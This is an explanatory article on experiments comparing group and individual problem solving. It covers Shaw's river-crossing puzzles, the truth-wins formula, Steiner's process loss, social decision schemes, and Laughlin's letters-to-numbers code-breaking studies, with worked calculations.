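# When groups outperform their best member: Laughlin's group problem-solving experiments, the claims made for diversity, and their critics

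## What it means for a group to beat its best member

Social psychologists study group problem solving by comparing people who work on a problem together with people who work on it alone. Their experiments have used river-crossing puzzles, codes, class examinations and imaginary plane crashes, and a group usually does better than the average person. Whether a group can do better than its best member is harder to settle. The American psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues reported that small groups solved certain code-breaking problems in fewer steps than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Critics reply that groups rarely go beyond what their members already know, while other researchers argue that variety among members can matter more than ability. The answer depends a good deal on what the experimenter compares the group with.

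### Why one person is the wrong comparison

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to a social psychology class. Twenty students worked in five randomly assigned same-sex groups of four, and the other 21 worked alone. In two of the puzzles, jealous husbands and their wives, or missionaries and cannibals, had to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who could be together. The third was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Groups succeeded in 8 of their 15 attempts (53 per cent) and individuals in 5 of their 63 (8 per cent). According to Hoppe's *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving* (1962), Shaw thought groups did better because discussion helped them reject wrong answers more efficiently.

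If four students work on the same puzzle in separate rooms, the chance that at least one solves it is higher than the chance that any particular one of them does. A group can therefore outperform an individual even if its members gain nothing from working together. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, illustrate this with an invented case of weight-pulling. If one person pulls 100 kg on average and a group of four pulls 105 kg, the group has beaten the individual but pulled far less than the 400 kg its members would be expected to pull in total if they worked separately.

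A fairer test compares a real group of four with a nominal group, which is four people who worked alone and whom the experimenter groups only on paper. Hoppe credits the term to a 1959 study by Faust, who drew the results of four such people at random and counted the puzzle as solved if any of them had solved it in time. Any difference between the real and nominal groups' results is then due to interaction, which can help or hurt.

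Groups that outperform single people can still do worse than the same number of people working separately. Hoppe describes a 1958 brainstorming experiment by Taylor, Berry and Block in which groups of four produced more ideas than single people did. But nominal groups, each made up of four people who had worked separately, produced more ideas than the real groups, more unusual ideas and ideas of higher quality. In 1955 Marquart used Shaw's puzzles to compare real groups with nominal groups of four and found no significant difference. Faust found that real groups did better than nominal groups on anagrams in one experiment, but the advantage disappeared when Faust repeated it. On spatial puzzles there was no difference either time.

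### The truth-wins formula

An experimenter can also calculate what a nominal group should achieve, given only how often individuals succeed. Suppose that a fraction *p* of people can solve a puzzle alone in the time allowed. A person picked at random fails with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *n* such people all fail is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. In every other case at least one of them has the answer, so the probability that a set of *n* people contains a solver is

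1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If three people in ten can solve a puzzle (*p* = 0.3), each member of a group of three fails with probability 0.7, and all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The probability that at least one member can solve it is therefore 1 − 0.343 = 0.657. If groups adopt the right answer whenever a member has it, about two in three should solve the puzzle, even if working together improves nobody's thinking. The truth-wins level is psychologists' term for the score a group would get if it solved every item that at least one member could solve alone.

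Jorgensen (1973) points out in *Group Size* that each further member adds less than the one before. If each person has a probability *p* = 0.3 of solving the problem, a second person raises the chance of a solution by 0.21, a third by 0.147, a fourth by 0.103 and a fifth by 0.072. The calculation also assumes that members succeed or fail independently. If three people always solve and fail the same puzzles, the chance that at least one of them succeeds stays at 0.3.

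The formula comes from Lorge and Solomon's *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (1955), which applied it to Shaw's figures. On the jealous-husbands puzzle, 3 of 21 individuals succeeded, so *p* is about 0.14, and for four people the formula gives 1 − 0.857^4, or 0.46. The table compares the predictions for all three puzzles with the real groups' results.

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Predicted share of groups of four | Real groups that solved it |
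|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands | 3 of 21 | 0.46 | 3 of 5 (0.60) |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 0.00 | 3 of 5 (0.60) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 | 0.33 | 2 of 5 (0.40) |

Lorge and Solomon accepted the formula for the husbands puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, where chance alone would produce a wider gap between prediction and result about four times in ten. They rejected it for the missionaries puzzle, where chance would do so only about three times in a hundred. None of the 21 individuals solved the missionaries puzzle, though that doesn't mean their true success rate was exactly zero. Under the formula, 60 per cent of groups would solve it if a fifth of individuals could. But if a fifth could, the chance that all 21 would fail would be roughly one in a hundred.

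With only five groups, one more success changes the success rate by twenty points, so a test on these data would fail to reject many wrong hypotheses. The real groups also did better than predicted on every puzzle. The formula, which assumes no benefit from discussion, accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between groups and individuals on the husbands puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, but none of it on the missionaries puzzle, which no individual solved. Lorge and Solomon weakened Shaw's case for discussion, but they did not show that discussion gave no help.

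They also noticed a result that the formula doesn't explain well. Two of the five groups solved all three puzzles and two solved none, while no individual solved more than one. Everyone took the puzzles in the same order, so perhaps groups learned more than individuals did from one puzzle to the next. Or perhaps a puzzle has stages, so that if one member can see how to start and another can finish, the pair will solve a puzzle that neither would have solved alone. On the husbands puzzle, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, and none of the groups did.

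Lorge and Solomon modelled a two-stage puzzle. They supposed that 15 per cent of people can do both stages, 15 per cent only the first, 15 per cent only the second and 55 per cent neither. Groups of four would then succeed 61 per cent of the time, against the 60 per cent that Shaw observed. This match is weak evidence for the model, because they chose the percentages to reproduce Shaw's result. But the model shows how a group could exceed the truth-wins level on whole puzzles by combining stages that different members can do.

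### Potential and process loss

The social psychologist Ivan Steiner offered a more general way to set the standard for group performance. In *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, Steiner (1966) made a group's output depend on its task and its members' resources, motivation and coordination. In his 1972 book, *Group Process and Productivity*, he sorted tasks by how members' contributions combine. In a disjunctive task, the group must settle on one answer, and only one member needs to solve the problem. Shaw's puzzles are disjunctive, at least if one ignores their stages. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates, as when several people guess the weight of an animal. In other tasks, members' contributions add up, as in pulling a rope, or the group can go only as fast as its weakest member, as in climbing a mountain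 roped together.

This distinction matters because averaging can beat the best member without any discussion. If two people guess that a 100 kg animal weighs 80 kg and 130 kg, their average is 105 kg, which is closer than either guess. Hoppe cites a 1924 experiment in which Gordon asked people to put a set of weights in order. A single person's ranking correlated with the true order at 0.41 on average (1 would be perfect agreement), while the averaged rankings of sets of 50 people correlated at 0.94. Gordon took this as evidence that group judgment is superior. Stroop then had one person rank the weights repeatedly, averaged those rankings, and got essentially the same result. Averaging had cancelled the errors, whether the rankings came from fifty people or one.

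Once the task type and the members' abilities fix what a group could achieve, Steiner's account reduces to a subtraction:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

If a hundred groups of three try the puzzle that three people in ten can solve, about 66 groups should have a member who can solve it, so their potential is about 66 solutions. If they produce 50, the process loss is about 16. Losses come mainly from poor coordination, as when members talk across one another or pass over a right answer, and from reduced effort, as when someone leaves the work to the rest. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give an example from Torrance's 1954 study of American bomber crews. About one crew in ten failed to adopt the right answer when the pilot had it before the discussion, compared with a third when the gunner, the lowest in rank, had it.

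In Hoppe's own experiments, pairs working on a difficult logic puzzle did much worse than Lorge and Solomon's formula predicted, apparently because one person took over whether or not that person was good at the puzzle. Groups of three solved it about as often as the formula predicted.

Steiner's subtraction formula has no term for a group that does better than its potential. In 1975, Hackman and Morris added one, which they called process gains. Researchers disagree about whether, and how often, such gains occur on problems with a right answer.

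### Three different best members

"Better than the best member" sounds exact, and researchers have meant at least three things by it.

A group's "best member" can mean the best of an equal number of *other* people who worked alone. The experimenter assigns some participants to groups and others to work individually, then ranks the individuals afterwards. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) used this design with problems in which the solver must work out a hidden rule, and compared each four-person group with four individuals ranked from best to fourth. Groups matched the second-best individual at finding correct rules and the best individual at avoiding implausible ones. Because group members never attempt the problem beforehand, they don't gain practice from a first attempt. The drawback is that no group is compared with its own strongest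 member.

"Best member" can also mean the group's own highest scorer. Members take a test alone, then take it again together, and the experimenter compares the group's score with the top individual score. This is closest to what most people would understand by the term, and a manager could use the result to decide whether to call a meeting or ask the most able person. But the top scorer may have been partly lucky that day. Hoppe summarises a 1952 study of the game of twenty questions in which groups of four needed about as many questions as the day's best individual, who was a different person each day.

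In the most demanding sense, the "best member" gets credit for a question if any member answered it correctly, so the best member may be one person on question 7 and another on question 8. The resulting score is the truth-wins level for the whole test, and no single member need have reached it.

On a single puzzle, a group's top scorer and its item-by-item best are the same person, so Shaw's data cannot be used to distinguish the two standards. On a longer test, the standards can differ widely. For example, one member of a three-person group might answer questions 1 to 6 of a ten-question test correctly, another 5 to 8, and the third only 8 and 9. If the group together gets seven right, it has beaten its highest scorer, who got six, but fallen short of the truth-wins level of nine, the number of questions that at least one member answered correctly. If the best of three other people who took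 the test alone scored eight, the group has also lost to that person. The dispute over class tests depends largely on the difference between these standards.

*Collective intelligence in teams*, a 2022 review, defines weak synergy as a group performing better than its average member, and strong synergy as a group performing better than its best member. The best member is normally the group's own highest scorer.

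In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (2014), Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues asked Romanian students to imagine that they had survived a plane crash in northern Canada and to rank twelve salvaged items by their value for survival. The students did this alone and then in 48 groups of about three, and the researchers scored each ranking by its distance from an expert's. Weak synergy is the group's score minus its members' average score, and strong synergy is the group's score minus its best member's score. The groups averaged −0.21 on weak synergy and −5.50 on strong synergy, so they did about as well as their average member and much worse than their best.

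In a second study, in the Netherlands, 79 groups averaged 9.80 on the weak measure and 0.01 on the strong. They clearly outperformed their average member and, on average, almost exactly matched their best. Whether that counts as strong synergy depends on the definition. The older one requires a group to do better than its best member, while *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), a paper on teams of language models (AI programs that work in text), also counts a tie.

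A group with strong synergy can still score below the truth-wins level, as the group with seven right answers does. Psychologists use the term "assembly bonus effect" for a result beyond anything the members could produce by working separately. The library record of *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?* (Tindale, Larson and colleagues, 1992) describes it as performance better than that of any individual member or any combination of members' efforts. Much of the argument over whether groups beat their best member arises because writers mean different things by "best member".

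## Laughlin's theory of when the right answer prevails in a group

The truth-wins formula assumes that a right answer always prevails, but groups like Torrance's bomber crews sometimes fail to adopt it. From the 1970s onwards, Patrick Laughlin studied when a correct minority or a single correct member will persuade the rest. *Basic Concepts in Group Problem Solving* (Laughlin, 2011), the opening chapter of the textbook *Group Problem Solving*, argues that cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals do. But the book concentrates on problems whose answers can be shown to be correct, and Laughlin's theory is largely about why that matters.

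### Problems with an answer someone can prove

In 1980 Laughlin arranged group tasks along a continuum. At one end are intellective tasks, such as algebra problems, which have an answer that a member can show to be correct. At the other end are judgmental tasks, such as choosing the best painting in a show, where the group only has to agree. Members can compare the paintings' technique, originality or emotional force, but no fact settles how much each should count. Jury decisions are close to the judgmental end for a different reason. The defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but a juror who has the right verdict often can't prove it from the evidence.

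Many problems lie in between, such as the puzzle of dividing a jug of milk into two equal parts in as few pourings as possible, using jugs of different sizes. Anyone can check that a proposed sequence of pourings works, but it is harder to show that no shorter sequence exists.

In a 1986 paper on mathematical problems, Laughlin and Ellis gave four conditions for a demonstrably correct answer. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, describe them as necessary and sufficient:

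1. The members agree on a system of ideas, such as algebra or the vocabulary of English, within which the problem has an answer.
2. They have enough information to work out the answer within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem themselves know enough to recognise the correct answer when someone proposes it.
4. At least one member has the correct answer, and has the ability, motivation and time to show the others that it is right.

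Suppose a group has to find the area of a circle of radius 5, using the formula A = πr². If one member works out 78.5 and the others can follow the squaring and the multiplication, they have no reason to disagree. If the question leaves out the radius, nobody can show that an answer is correct. If the others have never learned what the small 2 means, they have to take the solver's word for it.

Demonstrability therefore depends on the people as well as the problem, as Levine and Smith point out, and on what those people want. A brewer who has found an excellent recipe has little reason to explain it to a competitor. In the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), the business professor Nate Meikle describes an employee who cares more about pleasing the boss than about getting the answer right. Members' beliefs about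 the task matter too. Groups tend to mostly discuss facts that everyone already knows, but Stasser and Stewart found in 1992 that they did this less when the researchers presented the task as having a demonstrably correct answer.

### From a split of opinions to a group answer

To test a theory like this, a researcher needs to work out how groups combine their members' opinions. The psychologist James Davis introduced the tool for this, the theory of social decision schemes, in *Group decision and social interaction* (1973).

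A social decision scheme is a table. Each row stands for one way in which members' opinions might divide before the discussion, and the entries give the probability that a group divided in that way will settle on each possible answer. For a question with one right answer, let *q*ᵣ be the probability that exactly *r* of the *n* members start out right, and let *d*ᵣ be the probability that a group with *r* correct members gives the right answer. Then the probability that a group succeeds is

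*q*₀*d*₀ + *q*₁*d*₁ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ

The researcher can find the *q* values by testing the members alone beforehand, or calculate them from the success rate of individuals. The *d* values are a hypothesis about what happens in the discussion. If the predicted success rate is far from the rate real groups achieve, the hypothesis is wrong. The researcher can therefore test it without recording the discussion.

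Suppose one of four students has the right answer to a question and the other three share the same wrong one. Under "truth wins", one correct member is enough, so the group gets the question right. Under "truth-supported wins", a correct member needs the support of at least one other correct member, so the group gets it wrong. The group also gets it wrong under "majority wins", because three of the four members chose the wrong answer.

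If two students have the right answer and the other two share a wrong one, truth wins and truth-supported wins both predict that the group will succeed. Majority wins makes no prediction for a tie, so it needs an extra rule, the simplest being that the group is equally likely to choose either answer. Truth-supported wins is thus a compromise between the other two rules, since it lets two members persuade two others only if their answer is right.

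The table gives all five possible splits and the probability of each, assuming that three people in ten can answer the question alone and that members succeed independently.

| Members with the right answer | Probability of this split | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
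| 4 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted share of groups that succeed | | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Truth wins gives the same result as Lorge and Solomon's formula. If 30 per cent of people can answer a question alone, truth-supported wins predicts that a group of four will do only slightly better than one person picked at random. Majority wins predicts that the group will do worse, because most groups start with a wrong majority. If 60 per cent can answer alone, the predicted success rates are 97 per cent under truth wins, 82 per cent under truth-supported wins and 65 per cent under majority wins, all better than one person. When fewer than about 23 per cent can answer alone, truth-supported wins predicts that a group of four will do worse than one person, because the group needs two correct members.

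The three schemes differ only in the rows for one and two correct members. Experimenters can distinguish truth wins from truth-supported wins only by finding out whether groups adopt the correct answer when just one member has it.

### Which scheme fits which problem

In *Group size, member ability, and social decision schemes on an intellective task* (1975), Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues gave 510 college students the first part of the Terman Concept Mastery Test, a difficult test of verbal knowledge. The students took it alone, then again either alone or in groups of two to five whose members were all of high ability or all of low ability. Of the nine decision schemes the researchers had specified in advance, truth-supported wins fitted the results best, and the pattern was clearer in larger groups and in high-ability groups.

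Another scheme, which the researchers had derived from an earlier study of 240 four-person groups, fitted better than any of the nine. The test was fair because the scheme had to predict the answers of new groups. The scheme combined truth-supported wins with strong pressure on a single correct member to conform, and with some success for groups in which nobody had been right alone. Such a group exceeds the truth-wins level when it answers correctly. But a person may also get a question right on a second attempt without help, so the researchers needed the students who retook the test alone as a control.

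These students all took one test, so their results can't show whether the type of problem makes the difference. To find out, Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues (1976), in *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups*, gave the same groups two different tests. They studied 501 female high school students, some of whom worked alone in both rounds as controls. One test was the Remote Associates Test, in which the test-taker sees three words, such as *cottage*, *Swiss* and *cake*, and has to find a fourth that goes with all of them (*cheese*). The other was the Otis test of general mental ability.

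Truth wins fitted the Remote Associates Test best. On the Otis test, groups with three or four correct members followed truth-supported wins, and groups with two correct members or none gained something from working together. A single correct member again faced strong pressure to conform. Since the same groups took both tests, differences between people cannot explain why a lone correct member prevailed on one test and not on the other.

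Laughlin and Ellis's conditions offer an explanation. Anyone who hears the word *cheese* can immediately check it against the three clues. If only one member knows what a rare word means, that member can only assert it, and the others cannot recognise the answer as correct. If a second member gives the same meaning, the others have some evidence that it is right.

Levine and Smith find this pattern across the wider literature. The truth-wins rule fits algebra, puzzles whose solution is obvious once someone proposes it, and problems like the Tower of Hanoi. The truth-supported-wins rule fits vocabulary, general knowledge and analogies, where a right answer exists but is less obvious. Groups with judgmental tasks often follow the majority-wins rule, and juries are the best-studied case. Larger factions in a jury have more arguments and speaking time and can reward or punish other members socially,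 while jurors in a minority tend to doubt themselves.

Groups don't follow these schemes exactly. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, describes a 1938 experiment in which Thorndike had people answer questions alone and then in groups. When most members had been right alone, the group was right 79 per cent of the time, and when most had been wrong, it was right 44 per cent of the time. Under a strict majority scheme those figures would have been 100 and 0. A majority vote would have been right on 62 per cent of the questions, so the groups were right on about 0.62 × 0.79 + 0.38 × 0.44, or 66 per cent. Out of every hundred questions, discussion turned about 17 wrong majorities into right answers and about 13 right majorities into wrong ones, a net gain of about four.

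The evidence that demonstrability predicts which groups succeed is stronger than the evidence that demonstration causes their success. A scheme links members' opinions before a discussion to the group's answer after it, so a good fit doesn't show what the members did in between. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, note that few studies have observed group interaction directly, and that it remains unclear how far correct members demonstrate their solutions. Other members might follow someone merely because they sound confident, or might hear the answer and work out for themselves why it is right.

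### Finding the rule behind a row of cards

Laughlin's later experiments used rule induction, which means working out a general rule from examples. The experimenter thinks of a rule about playing cards, such as "eights only" or "two diamonds followed by two clubs", and lays down a card that fits it. On each trial, every member privately writes down a guess at the rule. The group then agrees on a joint guess and chooses a card to play. If the card fits the rule, the experimenter puts it to the right of the last card that did; if not, the experimenter puts it underneath. A session lasts about ten trials. People in the individual condition do the same task alone.

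Suppose the rule is "diamonds" and the first card is the four of diamonds. The members' guesses are "fours", "red cards", "even-numbered diamonds" and "diamonds". The group plays the four of spades, and the experimenter puts it underneath because it doesn't fit the rule. Anyone can now show that "fours" is wrong by pointing at that card. The other three guesses fit both cards, so the members can't show by argument which one is right. They have to pick one to test next. Playing the ten of hearts would rule out "red cards", and playing the seven of diamonds would rule out "even-numbered diamonds".

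The task is therefore partly intellective and partly judgmental. A member can prove that a guess contradicts the cards, but cannot prove that one surviving guess is better than another. Levine and Smith report that groups often choose among the surviving guesses by how many members support each one, as juries do. The correct rule still has an advantage, because no card will contradict it. Once a member proposes it, the group is very likely to adopt it eventually.

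Laughlin and colleagues used this task in their 1991 comparison of groups with ranked individuals. In the first of two experiments, groups matched only the second-best individuals at finding the correct rule, but they matched the best at avoiding nonplausible rules, those the cards had already contradicted. The theory would predict this, because one member who notices the contradicting card is enough to eliminate a bad guess, but a member with the right guess may not be able to show that it is better than the others.

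These rankings also correspond to Davis's schemes. When four people work alone on the same problem, the best of them succeeds if at least one of the four does, which is the rate truth-wins predicts for a group. The second-best succeeds only if at least two do, which is the rate truth-supported wins predicts. In the first experiment, then, groups found correct rules about as often as they would if a correct member needed the support of another correct member.

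The researchers also varied how much information the solvers could obtain. More information helped the groups, the best individuals and the second-best individuals, but not the third- and fourth-best. It also led to more disagreement within groups, and members responded by voting less and taking turns more. Groups more often settled on a rule that no member had proposed alone, but very few of these new rules were correct.

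In the second experiment, the solvers worked with five arrays of hypotheses and evidence and had more time. Groups matched the best individuals on both measures. According to Laughlin and Ellis, extra time should help because a correct member needs time to show the others the answer. But Laughlin and colleagues changed the evidence and the time together, so it is impossible to tell from these two experiments which change made the difference.

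### Why matching the best was the limit

Every scheme in the table above has a zero in its top row, meaning that a group fails if no member has the right answer. On a single problem, even a group that follows "truth wins" perfectly will therefore only match the best of an equal number of individuals. To beat the best individual, a group has to find answers that none of its members would have found alone.

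Demonstrability does little about that, because it helps a right answer prevail only after someone has found it. Levine and Smith describe an experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) in which people at networked computers chose numbers between 0 and 100, learned how many points each choice earned, and saw some of the other players' choices and scores. Everyone could see at once which choices were better, but Mason and colleagues still concluded that more communication is not always better. When many solutions look reasonably good, people who share everything may settle on the first decent one and miss better ones.

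The card task also gives a group few chances to outperform one good solver. In ten trials, a group and an individual each get ten yes-or-no results, which can distinguish at most 1,024 possible rules. A group can gain by choosing its cards more cleverly or reading the results more accurately, but it cannot get more than a yes or no from each card. A capable person working alone can also keep track of ten cards.

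This is probably why Laughlin turned to letters-to-numbers problems, the code-breaking problems of *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). Each trial in these problems can yield much more information, and the amount depends on how ambitious a question the solvers ask. In the 2011 textbook, the chapter on them directly follows the one on rule induction.

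## The letters-to-numbers experiments

In 2002 Laughlin, Bryan Bonner and Andrew Miner published *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, an experiment with a new kind of code-breaking problem. Laughlin reused the title with different subtitles for experiments in 2003 and 2006, and kept using the problem until 2012. These experiments are the main evidence that a small group can do better than the best of an equal number of people working alone on problems whose answers can be proved.

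### How the task works

In a letters-to-numbers problem, the experimenter randomly matches the letters A to J with the digits 0 to 9 and keeps the coding secret. The solver has to ask for information to work out the coding, whereas an ordinary cryptarithmetic puzzle, in which letters stand for the digits of a sum, provides everything the solver needs at the start. The solver's score is the number of trials it takes to find the whole coding, so lower scores are better.

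Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, took their instructions directly from the 2002 experiment. Each trial went like this:

1. The solver proposes an equation in letters, such as A + B = ?
2. The experimenter gives the answer, also in letters.
3. The solver guesses the value of one letter, such as A = 1.
4. The experimenter says whether the guess is true or false.
5. If the solver wants to, they propose a complete coding, and the experimenter says whether all of it is correct.

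Each group had to agree on one equation and one guess per trial. The solvers wrote down every equation and answer, so they didn't have to rely on memory. Wiley and Jensen stopped everyone after ten trials and gave a score of 11 to those who had not finished.

Suppose the secret coding is this:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |

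A solver begins by asking for A + E. The sum is 3 + 7 = 10, so the experimenter answers FC. Two different digits add up to at most 17, so a two-letter answer must begin with 1, and the solver knows that F = 1. C could still be 0 or anything from 2 to 7. The most likely values are 0, 2 and 3, each with a one in five chance, so the solver might guess that C = 0. The experimenter would say "true".

Wiley and Jensen's solvers seldom used more than two letters in an equation, although the rules allowed it. Their equations averaged between 2.1 and 2.4 letters. In the 2012 experiment, the researchers told some solvers to add up all ten letters.

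### What an equation can tell the solver

Adding all ten letters works well because the solver already knows that the digits 0 to 9 add up to 45, whatever the coding. If the experimenter answers DG, then D = 4 and G = 5. Laughlin's textbook calls this use of a known total the known-answer strategy.

The solver can do it again. The eight remaining letters must add up to 45 − 9 = 36, so their sum will show which letters stand for 3 and 6. With those gone, the remaining six add up to 27, and so on:

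| Trial | Letters added | Total known in advance | Experimenter's answer | Letters found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all ten | 45 | DG | D = 4, G = 5 |
| 2 | A, B, C, E, F, H, I, J | 36 | AJ | A = 3, J = 6 |
| 3 | B, C, E, F, H, I | 27 | IE | I = 2, E = 7 |
| 4 | B, C, F, H | 18 | FB | F = 1, B = 8 |

Only C and H are left, and one is 0 and the other 9. The solver guesses C = 0 on the fourth trial, and the reply identifies both letters whether the guess is right or wrong. The two digits found on each trial always add up to 9, so the totals follow the same pattern for every possible coding, and the method never takes more than four trials.

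A solver who ignored the equations and guessed the letters one after another would need about 30 trials on average. Wiley and Jensen's students averaged 9.67 when they worked alone. That was far better than guessing but still far from the best possible play, so groups had plenty of room to improve on it.

Longer equations are not necessarily better. Three different digits can add up to as much as 24, so if the solver asks for A + B + H and gets the answer IC, the letter I could stand for 1 or 2. The equation does not identify any letter for certain.

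Short equations can also rule out more than they seem to. There are 3,628,800 ways to match ten letters with ten digits. Fifteen pairs of digits are consistent with A + E = FC, and either digit of a pair could be A, which makes 30 possibilities. The other six letters can be matched with the remaining digits in 720 ways, so 30 × 720 = 21,600 codings survive. The sum of all ten letters leaves 40,320, so the short equation ruled out more codings even though it fixed only one letter. That result was lucky, since A + I = G leaves 161,280 codings and fixes no letter. The ten-letter sum always leaves 40,320 and is more informative on average.

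The information in short equations is hard to use. Suppose the solver has learned that C = 0, so that A + E = 10, and now asks for B + H. The answer is FE, or 17. By itself, this equation establishes only that F = 1, which the solver already knew. But B + H is 10 more than E, and E is 10 minus A. Working through the cases shows that A, B, E and H can take only 14 sets of values, which leaves only 336 possible codings out of more than three and a half million. The solver has to keep careful track of the cases to see this, and one mistake can rule out the true coding.

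So a solver can go wrong by asking poor questions or by missing what the answers imply. Other members can easily point out either mistake. If one member thinks F might be 2, another can reply that no two digits add up to 20. If someone asks for F − B after the group has learned that A + B = F, a partner can say that they already know the answer is A. The task nearly meets all of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for demonstrability, which the card task met only in part.

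### Groups against ranked individuals

Like Laughlin's 1991 card experiments, the 2002 experiment compared groups with ranked individuals, but it ranked them by the number of trials they had taken. Wiley and Jensen followed the same procedure and formed each nominal group from three people who had finished the experiment one after another.

The best individual in such a set is a demanding standard because the researchers pick that person after seeing the scores, which can reflect lucky early guesses. As in the 1991 experiments, that person is never a member of the group, but random assignment makes the best of three people outside the group a fair substitute, on average, for the group's own strongest member.

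The fullest test of group size is the 2006 *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, by Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues. Individuals and groups of two, three, four or five each solved two problems. In *Three-person groups best for problem-solving*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, Jarrett (2006) reports that 760 students took part. Jarrett also mentions 40 problems, but 40 is more likely to be the number of groups of each size, since 40 groups each of two, three, four and five people would use 560 students and leave 200 to work alone, enough for 40 nominal groups of five.

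Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals, and they proposed more complex equations. Pairs did no better than the best of two individuals. The larger groups also beat the pairs but did not differ reliably from one another. Laughlin and colleagues concluded that three people are "necessary and sufficient" to beat the best individuals on highly intellective problems.

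The best of five people will usually be better than the best of three, so a five-person group has to beat a stronger individual than a three-person group does. The five-person groups did this even though they solved the problems no faster than the three-person groups. If larger groups never improved on groups of three, their lead over the best individual would shrink as the groups grew and eventually disappear, but the experiment tested no groups larger than five.

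The scoring also favours groups because it counts trials and ignores the time people spend. Three people who find the coding in six trials beat a person who needs eight, even if they took an hour and the other person took twenty minutes. If the measure were total hours worked, a group of three would have to finish in under a third of the best individual's time to come out ahead. Counting trials makes sense when each test is expensive compared with people's time, as in a laboratory that pays for every experiment, but less sense when people are the main cost. Jarrett quotes the researchers as calling three-person groups "obviously a more efficient use of human and logistic resources", but they were comparing them with groups of four and five.

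These experiments do not test whether diverse groups do better. The researchers assigned members at random and did not vary how much the members of a group differed in knowledge, methods or background. Differences between members may have helped, but the experiments can only show what happens when students work together instead of separately.

### Where the gain comes from

Laughlin argued that groups do better because people working together propose more informative equations, catch each other's errors and process the information jointly. The 2006 results support the first part directly, since the groups' equations were more complex than those of the best individuals. Error-catching is harder to observe, because a trial count shows that a group finished early but not whether this was because someone spotted a mistake.

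Groups could beat the best individual even if discussion doesn't make anyone think better than they do alone. Lorge and Solomon's two-stage puzzle showed how members can combine different stages of a solution, and a problem that takes several trials gives them many chances to do so. Suppose, as an invented example, that a problem takes six steps and that on every trial a person has an even chance of finding the next one. Someone working alone will take 12 trials on average. A group of three that moves forward whenever any member finds the next step will do so on an average of seven trials out of eight, and so will take about 6.9 trials (6 ÷ 7/8). The quickest of three people working separately will average about 9.3.

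| Size | Group that always uses a right step | Quickest of the same number working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 8.5 |

Everyone in this example is equally able, and nobody thinks better in a group. The group wins because the best individual has to find all six steps alone, while in the group a different person can find each one. This advantage depends on the members not all getting stuck at the same time.

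The example fits part of the 2006 pattern, because going from three members to five saves less than one trial, a difference an experiment could easily miss. It does not fit the results for pairs. If pairs always used a right step when either member had it, they would beat the best of two individuals by about two trials, but Laughlin's pairs did no better than the best of two.

Perhaps pairs don't always recognise the right step. If two people who disagree pick one of their proposals at random, they will move forward on half the trials and need 12 in all, the same as one person working alone. Real pairs, which roughly matched the best of two, would fall between choosing at random and always recognising the right step. In a group of three, a member who has found the right step needs to persuade only one of the other two to have a majority. That would explain why the third person matters so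 much, though the 2006 results cannot confirm it.

In the same example, if a member with the right step always needed the support of someone who had also found it, as in truth-supported wins, a group of three would move forward on half its trials and do no better than the average individual. To beat the best individual, the group must often accept a step that only one member has found. Laughlin's theory predicts that it will do so when that member can prove the step is right.

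### Telling people how to play

In the 2006 experiment, groups asked better questions and finished sooner, but something else, such as greater care, could have caused both. To find out whether better questions lead to faster solutions, an experimenter has to vary the questions. Laughlin, Zander, Knievel and Tan had taken a step toward this in 2003, with an experiment on "informative equations and effective strategies" that gave solvers five different sets of instructions.

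In 2012 Carey and Laughlin published a more direct test. Three-person groups and individuals solved the problems under five conditions, each with instructions to follow a different strategy. The researchers also ran simulations to find how many trials each strategy should take when nobody misreads an answer or forgets a deduction. The difference between this baseline and the number of trials a group or individual took reflects how well they carried out the strategy.

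Participants performed best when told to add all ten letters, the instruction that draws the most information from an equation. Groups generally needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals, even though everyone had been given a strategy. This suggests that groups were not only more likely to think of a good strategy but also better at carrying it out, which fits Laughlin's claims about errors and joint processing.

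The separation isn't clean, however. A solver told to add all ten letters learns D and G on the first trial, but still has to notice that the other eight letters add up to 36. A group has more people who might notice this, so some of its lead under the same instructions could still come from finding a better method.

Laughlin, Carey and Kerr (2008), in *Group-to-Individual Problem-Solving Transfer*, studied what members carry over from group work to solving problems alone. Sets of three people solved four letters-to-numbers problems in a row, either as a group (G) or individually (I), in one of five orders: GGGG, GGGI, GGII, GIII or IIII. On the second problem, for example, people in the GIII condition worked alone after solving one problem in a group, people in the IIII condition worked alone after solving one problem alone, and people in the other three conditions worked in their groups.

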